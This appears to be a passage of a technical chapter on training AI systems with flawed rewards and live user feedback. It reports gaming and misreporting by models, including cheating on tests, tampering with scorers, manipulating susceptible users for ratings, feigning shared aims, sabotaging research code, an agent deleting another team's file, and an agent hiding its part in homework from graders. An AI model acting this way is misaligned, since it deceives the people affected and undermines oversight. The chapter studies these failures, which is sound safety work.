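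A random reward has $J = 0$, so by the analysis above it should teach nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on coin tosses, and its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues also tried other rewards:

| What the reward favoured | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
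| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* explains this as a side effect of *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far an update may change the probability of a token. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%. Further lucky scores then no longer raise its probability, but unlucky ones still lower it. A token at 85% would have an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Random scores therefore tend to make common choices more common. This model already tended to reason in program code, without running it, and after practice it did so more often,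 which happened to be associated with correct answers.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searched the network for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But the paper counted every question the model got right only after training as memorised, which assumes part of the conclusion.

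Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal, and they also observed gains in other model families. They attribute the result largely to the strength of the starting model. The dispute is still open because these studies used different prompts and settings.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. The model's usual score had therefore understated what it could do, and almost any disturbance could raise it. So developers who report a gain from a noisy score should use random rewards as a control and show that the control doesn't produce the same gain.

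### When a fake scores higher

When the scorer's errors depend on what the system does, training can select a method that never works. Suppose the scorer still has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, but there is also a fake method that never does the job and passes 90% of the time. The honest method that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.52 and the fake scores 0.9, so training selects the fake. Improving the honest method doesn't change this. Even if it succeeded every time, it would score only 0.8, because the scorer rejects a fifth of real successes. These false rejections, which look harmless on their own, widen the fake's lead.

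Testing the scorer before practice would hardly reveal the problem. If 1% of the first attempts are fakes, 12% of failures pass instead of 10%. The rate rises only later, when the policy has learned to produce fakes.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect under controlled conditions. Their language models practised sums with decimal numbers, for which the right answer is always known, while the researchers built particular errors into the scorer. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies for several of them:

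| Built-in error | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Passes any answer that contains the word "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any answer that contains the word "python" | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of its answers and kept calculating. Every answer then passed, so correct answers no longer scored higher than wrong ones, and the model's accuracy levelled off. With "python", the model started writing its answers as program code and making up the program's output, so it unlearned the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues also had the scorer reject correct answers in a particular format. The model soon avoided that format, so the rejections only delayed training.

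The damage a trigger word did was predictable from how far answers with the word scored above the average and how often the untrained model used it. A trigger that worked only half the time did no harm. That agrees with the example above, where a fake that passes half the time scores 0.5, just below the honest 0.52.

The scorer's overall error rate predicted much less. When the scorer accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, accuracy levelled off. When it accepted near misses on only one side, accuracy collapsed, even though the scorer made fewer errors. Aiming at the right answer is still safest when near misses on both sides are accepted, but when only one side is accepted, it is safer to aim slightly toward that side.

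### Making the scorer harder to fool

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, most rules that match answers reject too much, and most language models acting as judges accept too much. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, whereas a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. This pattern favours using rules to score practice, since a policy can't turn a false rejection into a reward. Tests of program code are a partial exception, because they can pass wrong solutions. For 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

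A more accurate scorer often helps less than expected. One trained judge was far better than a standard rule-based checker at telling right answers from wrong ones, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. Having a small model recheck each rejected answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer.

Developers can also train a judge on fakes that people or programs have found. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false passes during practice from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred before. But a new search against the improved judges still found inputs with false-pass rates of 8.75% to 31%. Training on known fakes is evidently worthwhile, but it does not make a judge safe.

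Using several scorers helps if they have different weaknesses. Suppose three scorers decide by majority vote, each with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, and their errors are independent. The honest method's score rises from 0.52 to 0.55. If the fake exploits a weakness of only one scorer and the others treat it like any failure, the fake's score drops from 0.9 to 0.17. If all three share the weakness, the fake's score rises to 0.97.

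Feedback from language models used as judges seems closer to the kind that can be exploited. In one of the surveyed studies, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. Weighting their votes in better ways closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

An expert can also keep practice from going wrong by scoring some of the attempts correctly, but this takes a lot of scoring. In the arithmetic experiments, using correct scores in every tenth training step was enough to make a plateau temporary. Preventing a collapse required correct scores in every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger word. For a packing robot, this would mean having someone look inside half the boxes.

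### Too much of a good reward

A developer can also limit how far practice may move the policy from the reference policy. In the earlier example with the fake, suppose that 59.4% of the reference policy's attempts are real successes, which score 0.8, 39.6% are honest failures, which score 0.1, and 1% are fakes, which score 0.9. Under the usual penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

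| Penalty | Average score | Real successes | Fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.52 | 59% | 1% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.63 | 74% | 1.4% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.80 | 96% | 4.4% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.87 | 29% | 71% |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.90 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

As the penalty gets weaker, the score keeps rising, but real success rises and then falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. A developer who saw only the second column would choose the worst policy in the table.

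Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A *reward model* is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Asking people to judge every answer during practice would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. A policy then practised against one of the small models, while the researchers used the large model's scores as the true quality of the policy's answers.

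They measured the distance between the new policy and the original as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the average log ratio used in the penalty. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \ln d)$$

The constant $c_1$ describes how useful the reward is at first, and $c_2$ describes how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness. Setting the derivative to zero shows that true quality is highest at $d = e^{c_1/c_2 - 1}$. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.4$, the gain is 1.45 at a distance of 2 and reaches its maximum of 1.79 at 4.5. It then falls to 1.35 at 8 and to zero at 12.2, where the policy is no better than before practice. The small model's own score keeps rising long after true quality peaks.

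A simpler way to use a reward model is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one it rates highest. With this method, the gain followed $R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2 d)$, which rises to a peak and then falls, so over-optimisation occurs even without training. Larger reward models and more comparison data raised the peak.

The penalty for distance was less useful than many developers had assumed. At a given distance, it let the policy reach a higher score from the small model, but true quality was no better. In these experiments it had much the same effect as ending practice early. That is still valuable if the developer knows roughly where true quality peaks, which requires some measurement of it. The numbers may not apply to human judgment, since a 6-billion-parameter model probably has simpler preferences than people do.

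The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on people's choices and found a similar rise and fall, often before training had gone through the data once.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a penalty for distance can fail altogether if very large scoring errors are not rare enough. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score of 1,000 by mistake. Raising the share of such answers to 1% adds 10 to the average reward but only 0.08 to the distance $D_{\text{KL}}$, so almost no penalty would be large enough to prevent the change. Restricting scores to 0 or 1 rules out errors of this size, which is one reason to prefer such scores.

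Using groups of reward models has had mixed results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with several small reward models and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. When they used the lowest of the models' ratings, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement between the models, over-optimisation practically disappeared when picking the best of $n$ answers. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for distance from the starting model.

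In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that groups of reward models worked better than single ones, particularly when their members had been pretrained separately, but that policies still learned to produce answers that all the members overrated.

Fresh labels address the cause more directly. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and people can label these new answers to train the reward model further. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated several rounds of this and found less over-optimisation in each, but the gains shrank from round to round. A policy that had gone wrong in an early round often failed to recover unless practice restarted from the original model, much as RECAP restarts from its pretrained policy in every round.

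### When users give the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

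A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Say the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ in the total, the candid answer leads by

$$0.2\,(1-w) - 0.4\,w = 0.2 - 0.6\,w$$

The lead is gone once user ratings make up a third of the reward. Below that weight, the ratings do no visible harm in this example, so a cautious first trial that gives them a low weight could look fine.

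OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automatic tests looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to go ahead. The trial did little to check the new reward, because it measured the same kind of approval from the same kind of people. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much each change contributed, so it is weak evidence about thumbs-up ratings in particular.

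Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users in conversations about personal problems, bookings and other everyday matters. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally towards everyone else.

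Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, which raises their ratings from 0.6 to 1.0 and lowers everyone else's from 0.6 to 0.2. A model that manipulates everybody averages 0.22, so training quickly discourages that. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users averages 0.608, slightly more than the 0.6 for honest answers, so training favours it. The average rating barely changes, and someone reading 50 random conversations would find about one that was manipulative.

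The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety training into the practice and using another language model to filter out manipulative conversations. Both remedies helped in some settings but made the problem worse in others, because the model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The simulated users were probably easier to tell apart than real ones, so real systems may learn to manipulate users more slowly, but they also have far more conversations to learn from.

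As Byrnes warned, more feedback from the same users can't correct ratings that the system has manipulated. Scores from people outside the conversation can correct them if those people see enough of it, but such scores are slower and more expensive to collect than a thumbs-up.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2024 that reward hacking, such as cheating on programming tests, can lead to more serious misbehaviour. In an artificial setting, its researchers trained a model on increasingly serious ways to game a task, beginning with flattery. In a final task that it had never practised, the model altered its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.1%).

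The follow-up was more realistic and found much larger effects. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), also mostly at Anthropic, told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. The model then practised on a selection of the programming tasks Anthropic uses to train its real models. As expected, it learned to cheat. At the same point in training, it began to do other things that nobody had rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on their own study's code, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

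MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the model generalises from human writing, in which people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways too. If so, each reward for cheating also makes the model more dishonest in general. One of their remedies supports this explanation. During practice, they added a line to the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

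Inoculation therefore reduces the side effects of cheating but doesn't stop the cheating. Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations led to good behavior in chats, but the model still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Safety training on more varied tasks worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat. Other results suggest that mild or rare examples of cheating can be enough to cause more of it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model trained on mild forms of cheating became more willing to cheat when doing so required causing serious harm and avoiding oversight, although the model may have noticed that it was in a test. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models were trained on a stronger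 model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of practice, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the solutions that contained cheating beforehand prevented this.

A model may also learn to pursue a high score for its own sake. OpenAI calls this *reward-seeking* on its alignment blog, meaning that the model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. When developers repair the scorer, a policy that has learned a single exploit through simple reward hacking loses its advantage, but a reward-seeking policy would look for another weakness. It would also behave well whenever it believed the grader wanted good behaviour, which makes it hard to detect.

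Cheating can spread between models without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 language-model agents that worked in teams and could see each other's submissions. With no earlier submissions to see, 33% cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would count. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

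The habit carried over to new problems. When given a new task and an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. The effect comes from what the agents had read, so it should disappear when they start afresh. But records of agents' work often become training data, which could make the copying permanent. This evidence suggests that developers should delete rejected cheats from shared records instead of just labelling them.

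### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026 TechCrunch reported on a comparison of leading models by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

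The tracker's reward-hacking test covers 20 models. The table combines the test's figures with those in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises TechCrunch's report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
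| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, so training agents by reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to a high rate of cheating. The tracker doesn't show what Google changed between the two models.

Small differences at the top mean little. Each scenario counts for 4 percentage points, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan (2026) says in its press release that it pays for its public tests itself and keeps control of the findings, though it also does private testing for AI developers. It keeps the scenarios secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model really cheated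 in a particular run.

Such judgments are fairly reliable in clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked three ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks against human review. A language model that read the agent's work was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and additional hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Detection is still poor in harder cases. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, scores for detecting cheats that depend on the meaning of the task instead of visible tampering ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

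Closing the loopholes in the tasks may work better than catching the agents that use them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), 13 models from four companies worked on tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a required check. When Thaman made the scoring programs harder to game, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. But the agents had not practised on these tasks, and a policy that trains against the hardened scoring programs for thousands of steps has many more chances to find a remaining loophole.

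## Learning from a system in daily use

A system in service works on real tasks, and the people who use it respond to the results. Developers can train the system on those responses in a loop:

1. Log what the system observed, what it did, which version of the policy was running and how likely that version was to choose this action.
2. Wait for the outcome and log it too.
3. Turn the outcome into a reward, a correction or an example to copy.
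4. Update the policy and check the new version for faults.
5. Release it and start logging again.

The 96 phone-packing robots learned in a similar loop, with a person marking each episode. A company with millions of users can't pay someone to judge every result, so it has to infer success from how users normally behave. It also has to decide how long to wait for an outcome, how often to update the policy and what to ask users to agree to.

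### The reward for pressing Tab

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on these responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

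$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model learns to show only suggestions with a chance above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the network raises the average reward fastest:

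$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,R(s,a)\right]$$

The average is over suggestions $a$ that the current model makes in situations $s$. After an update, the old suggestions are off-policy, so Cursor needs new ones. It releases the new version to users and collects the data for the next update within 1.5 to 2 hours. Such short rounds are possible because the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

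The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the improvement was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the predecessor's suggestions, they would have rejected about 30% fewer suggestions with the new model.

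### Waiting for the outcome

An accepted suggestion can still contain a bug, but Cursor would have to wait to find out. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 12 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it, the loop counts it as rejected, which could teach the model to keep its suggestions short. A longer limit would reduce this error but delay training.

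Cursor uses slower signals for Composer, its coding agent, which works through a whole request, reading files and running commands as it goes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. The new version must pass automatic tests before release. A full round takes about five hours.

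Randomly assigned users compared the new and old versions of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error. The first two measures also resemble the responses the model trained on, so they are weaker evidence of better code than a drop in bugs would be.

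A five-hour round favours outcomes that arrive quickly. If a user finds a bug two weeks after accepting an edit, Cursor may have released more than 60 versions by then, so the bug is weak evidence about the current version. Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents work for hours without supervision. Feedback will then be rarer, but they think it will be clearer because the user will judge a finished result.

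### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor originally discarded training episodes in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to send invalid commands when it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.4, whereas an invalid command removes the episode from training, which is equivalent to a reward of zero. A reward of zero for doing nothing teaches Tab when to stay silent, but Composer's users were waiting for an answer. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

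Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalise code that Composer hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. That holds for a broken command, which any user can see, but less so for faults that users like, as OpenAI found when it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings. Even with the clarifying questions, the developers caught the problem through their own monitoring.

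### How often to update, and with whose data

Cursor updates often because its training method needs fresh data. A model that only predicts outcomes may need far fewer updates. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency department records from 2018 to 2023 to test a model that predicts which patients will need a hospital bed. The score in the table is the chance that the model rates a random admitted patient as more likely to be admitted than a random patient who went home.

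| Retraining | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.875 |
| Every six months | 0.893 |
| Every three months | 0.892 |

Retraining twice a year helped a little, and retraining more often did not help further. However, the model's predictions could not influence these past admissions, so the test did not cover the main danger of retraining on data from a system in use.

Cursor does not say in either post what users have agreed to, although its method depends on recording what they do with their code. Consent also affects what the model learns. If companies with confidential code opt out, the data will include neither their code nor their programmers' rejections. The model could then get worse for those companies while every measure based on the remaining users improves.

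### Replies that say what to do instead

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses users' replies to train OpenClaw, an agent that works on a user's own computer. It uses replies that only score the agent's work, such as "that's wrong", differently from replies that also give a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first".

After each response, a second language model reads what came next, such as the user's reply or an error message. It scores the response several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority score becomes the reward. If the reply contains a useful correction, the second model also condenses it into a short hint. In a form of self-distillation, the original model then recomputes the probability of each token in its response with the hint added to its prompt. Tokens that become less likely with the hint were probably part of the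 mistake.

The training loss combines both signals:

$$L = w_{\text{RL}}\,L_{\text{score}} + w_{\text{OPD}}\,L_{\text{hint}}$$

Both weights are 1 by default. Scores are available after almost every response, while hints are rarer but apply to individual tokens.

A bad hint can change the probabilities drastically, so Wang and colleagues limit its effect in two ways. They generate several hints and choose the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. They also cap the difference in log probability for each token. With a cap of 1, a fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.001 counts as −1 instead of −6.2.

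They tested the method with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions passed before the agent met a user's wishes in its first response three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee leave the model unchanged and store what they learn from earlier sessions.

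| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals worked clearly better than using either alone. But with a separate model for each user, training was no faster than storing notes, and notes are easier to delete if a user withdraws consent. The choice of hint also mattered. In a test with a larger model, randomly chosen hints brought no benefit over scores alone (16.1 sessions compared with 15.8).

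The users were language models, and their wishes were easy to detect. The assistant counted any grading response of at least 100 tokens as detailed enough. Real users are less consistent and often don't explain what bothered them. Pleasing the user can also harm someone else. To satisfy the student, the agent learned to hide its part in the homework from the people grading it.

### The loans nobody made

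When Cursor's model shows no suggestion, nobody finds out whether the programmer would have accepted one. The same gap occurs wherever a decision determines which outcomes become known. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes it in lending, where the lender sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

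Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. If it predicts 90% for a group that really repays 70% of the time, it makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the prediction. But if it predicts 70% for a group that would repay 90% of the time, it makes no loans to that group and gets no repayment data to correct the prediction, so the error can last indefinitely.

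Retraining can even make such errors worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example. Applicants belong to one of two groups, and all of them would repay. The larger group contains 90% of applicants. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, between 0 and a maximum $B$. It gives the smaller group a score of $\theta$ and the larger group a score of $-\theta$, and it approves anyone with a score of at least 0.

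If the model is trained on everyone's outcomes, the best value is $\theta = 0$, which approves everybody. But if $\theta$ starts slightly above 0, the lender approves only the smaller group. All of them repay, so retraining raises $\theta$ to its maximum. With $B = 3$, the model then predicts a 5% chance of repayment for people who would all have repaid.

The example depends on a rigid model in which confidence in one group lowers the prediction for the other. A model with a separate parameter for each group would not lower the second prediction, but would still have no data to correct that prediction.

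Past human decisions can also skew what a model learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on cases that people selected predicts the outcome for someone whom a person would select, which may differ from the outcome for everyone with the same data. Say one in five applicants with a short work history has a guarantor. Those with a guarantor repay 95% of the time and the others 60%. If a loan officer approves only those with a guarantor and the database doesn't record guarantors, the model learns that applicants with a short work history repay 95% of the time. The true figure for the whole group is 67%, so a lender that replaced the officer with this model would lose a lot of money.

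### Patrols that follow their own records

Sometimes the system's choices also determine where it looks next. For example, two districts may have equal crime, but past records happen to show 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. The police send every patrol to the district with the higher count, and each visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime. After 100 visits, the first district has about 21 recorded incidents and the second still has 10. The first now has about twice as many recorded incidents, despite equal crime, because the police sent no patrols to the second.

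Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study a milder rule, in which chance decides each patrol's destination in proportion to the recorded counts. If the counts are $n_A$ and $n_B$, and a visit finds a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the next recorded incident comes from district A with probability

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

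If crime rates are equal, each district's share of patrols eventually settles, but at a random level that more data of the same kind wouldn't correct. With starting values of 11 and 10, the first district's final share averages 52%, and about a third of the time it falls outside the range from 42% to 63%.

If the rates differ, one district eventually gets every patrol, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. This can take a very long time if the police keep all their records. At those rates, if both counts start at 10 and grow as expected, the district with more crime gets 90% of patrols only after the other has recorded about 35 billion incidents.

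Deleting old records speeds up the process, because each new incident then changes the shares more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimated rates of drug crime and giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Within 1,000 days, practically all simulated patrols were going to the district with more crime, which had only 56.7% of the two districts' drug crime.

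Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police go. If these reports and crimes found on patrol count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols, much closer to its true share. But this assumes that residents of both districts report the same proportion of crimes, which is often untrue.

### Predictions that change the patient's outcome

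A doctor who acts on a prediction can change the outcome, whereas a lender who refuses a loan never finds out whether it would have been repaid. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients for whom a model predicts at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. It stays there even if ECMO machines improve, because no such patient is ever treated.

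Monitoring accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the prediction of 0% is correct for patients who don't get the treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes this as a general danger and adds that a loss of accuracy can be a sign that a model is helping.

That happens when doctors prevent what the model predicts. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with certain warning signs would go into septic shock, and early treatment prevents 30 of these cases. The records then show a risk of 10%. A model retrained on them will stop flagging these patients, doctors will stop treating them early, and the risk will return to 40%.

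In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American hospital systems. They set a model to identify 90% of the patients who would die and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, depending on how often doctors followed its predictions and how well their treatment worked.

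One model can also spoil the data for another. In a simulation, a new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after being trained on data from a period when doctors were already using a model for kidney injury. The researchers had to assume how doctors would react, so the exact losses are uncertain. No single way of updating models worked in every case. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the researchers therefore advise developers to simulate each model's updating plan at every site that will use the model.

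### Trying what the system would reject

The most direct remedy is to choose differently in a few randomly selected cases. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and normally approves 6,000. It also lends to a random 5% of the other 4,000, or 200 people. If 70% of them repay, the lender can estimate the repayment rate of rejected applicants to within about six percentage points. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $6,000, the experiment loses about $220,000. The 60 defaults also harm the borrowers. Wei includes the losses from decisions made during learning in the definition of the problem, so a lender judges a method by those losses as well as by its final policy.

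In a code editor, the same remedy produces a few unwanted suggestions. Cursor's training method already requires some randomness because it compares the rewards of different actions. But the randomness shrinks as the model becomes more certain, so whoever trains it may have to set a minimum.

### Weighting by the chance of being observed

The lender can't simply add the 200 extra loans to its other data, because they stand for 4,000 people. It should weight each outcome by 1 divided by the probability of observing it:

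$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{observed}} \frac{y_i}{e_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants, $y_i$ is 1 if applicant $i$ repaid and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is the applicant's chance of getting a loan. The regular loans have $e_i = 1$ and a weight of 1, and the extra loans have $e_i = 0.05$ and a weight of 20. If 95% of the regular borrowers repay, the estimate for all applicants is (5,700 + 20 × 140) / 10,000 = 85%, compared with 94% without weights.

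Large weights make the estimate less precise. With only 20 extra loans, each would have a weight of 200, and the standard error would rise from 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points.

Ensign and colleagues correct the patrol data with a version of weighting. If a district gets 90% of patrols, the software discards 90% of the crimes that patrols find there and 10% of those found in the other district. Equal crime rates then produce equal counts. In their simulations, the shares of patrols moved towards the true crime rates. But at a 90–10 split, the software discards 82% of all crimes found, so it learns slowly.

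Weighting fails when the chance of observation is zero, as in the district that no patrol visits, or when the choice depended on something missing from the data, such as a guarantor. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can identify a single answer from selected data only under assumptions that rule out both problems. Without those assumptions, the data give at best a range of possible answers.

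### A group without the system

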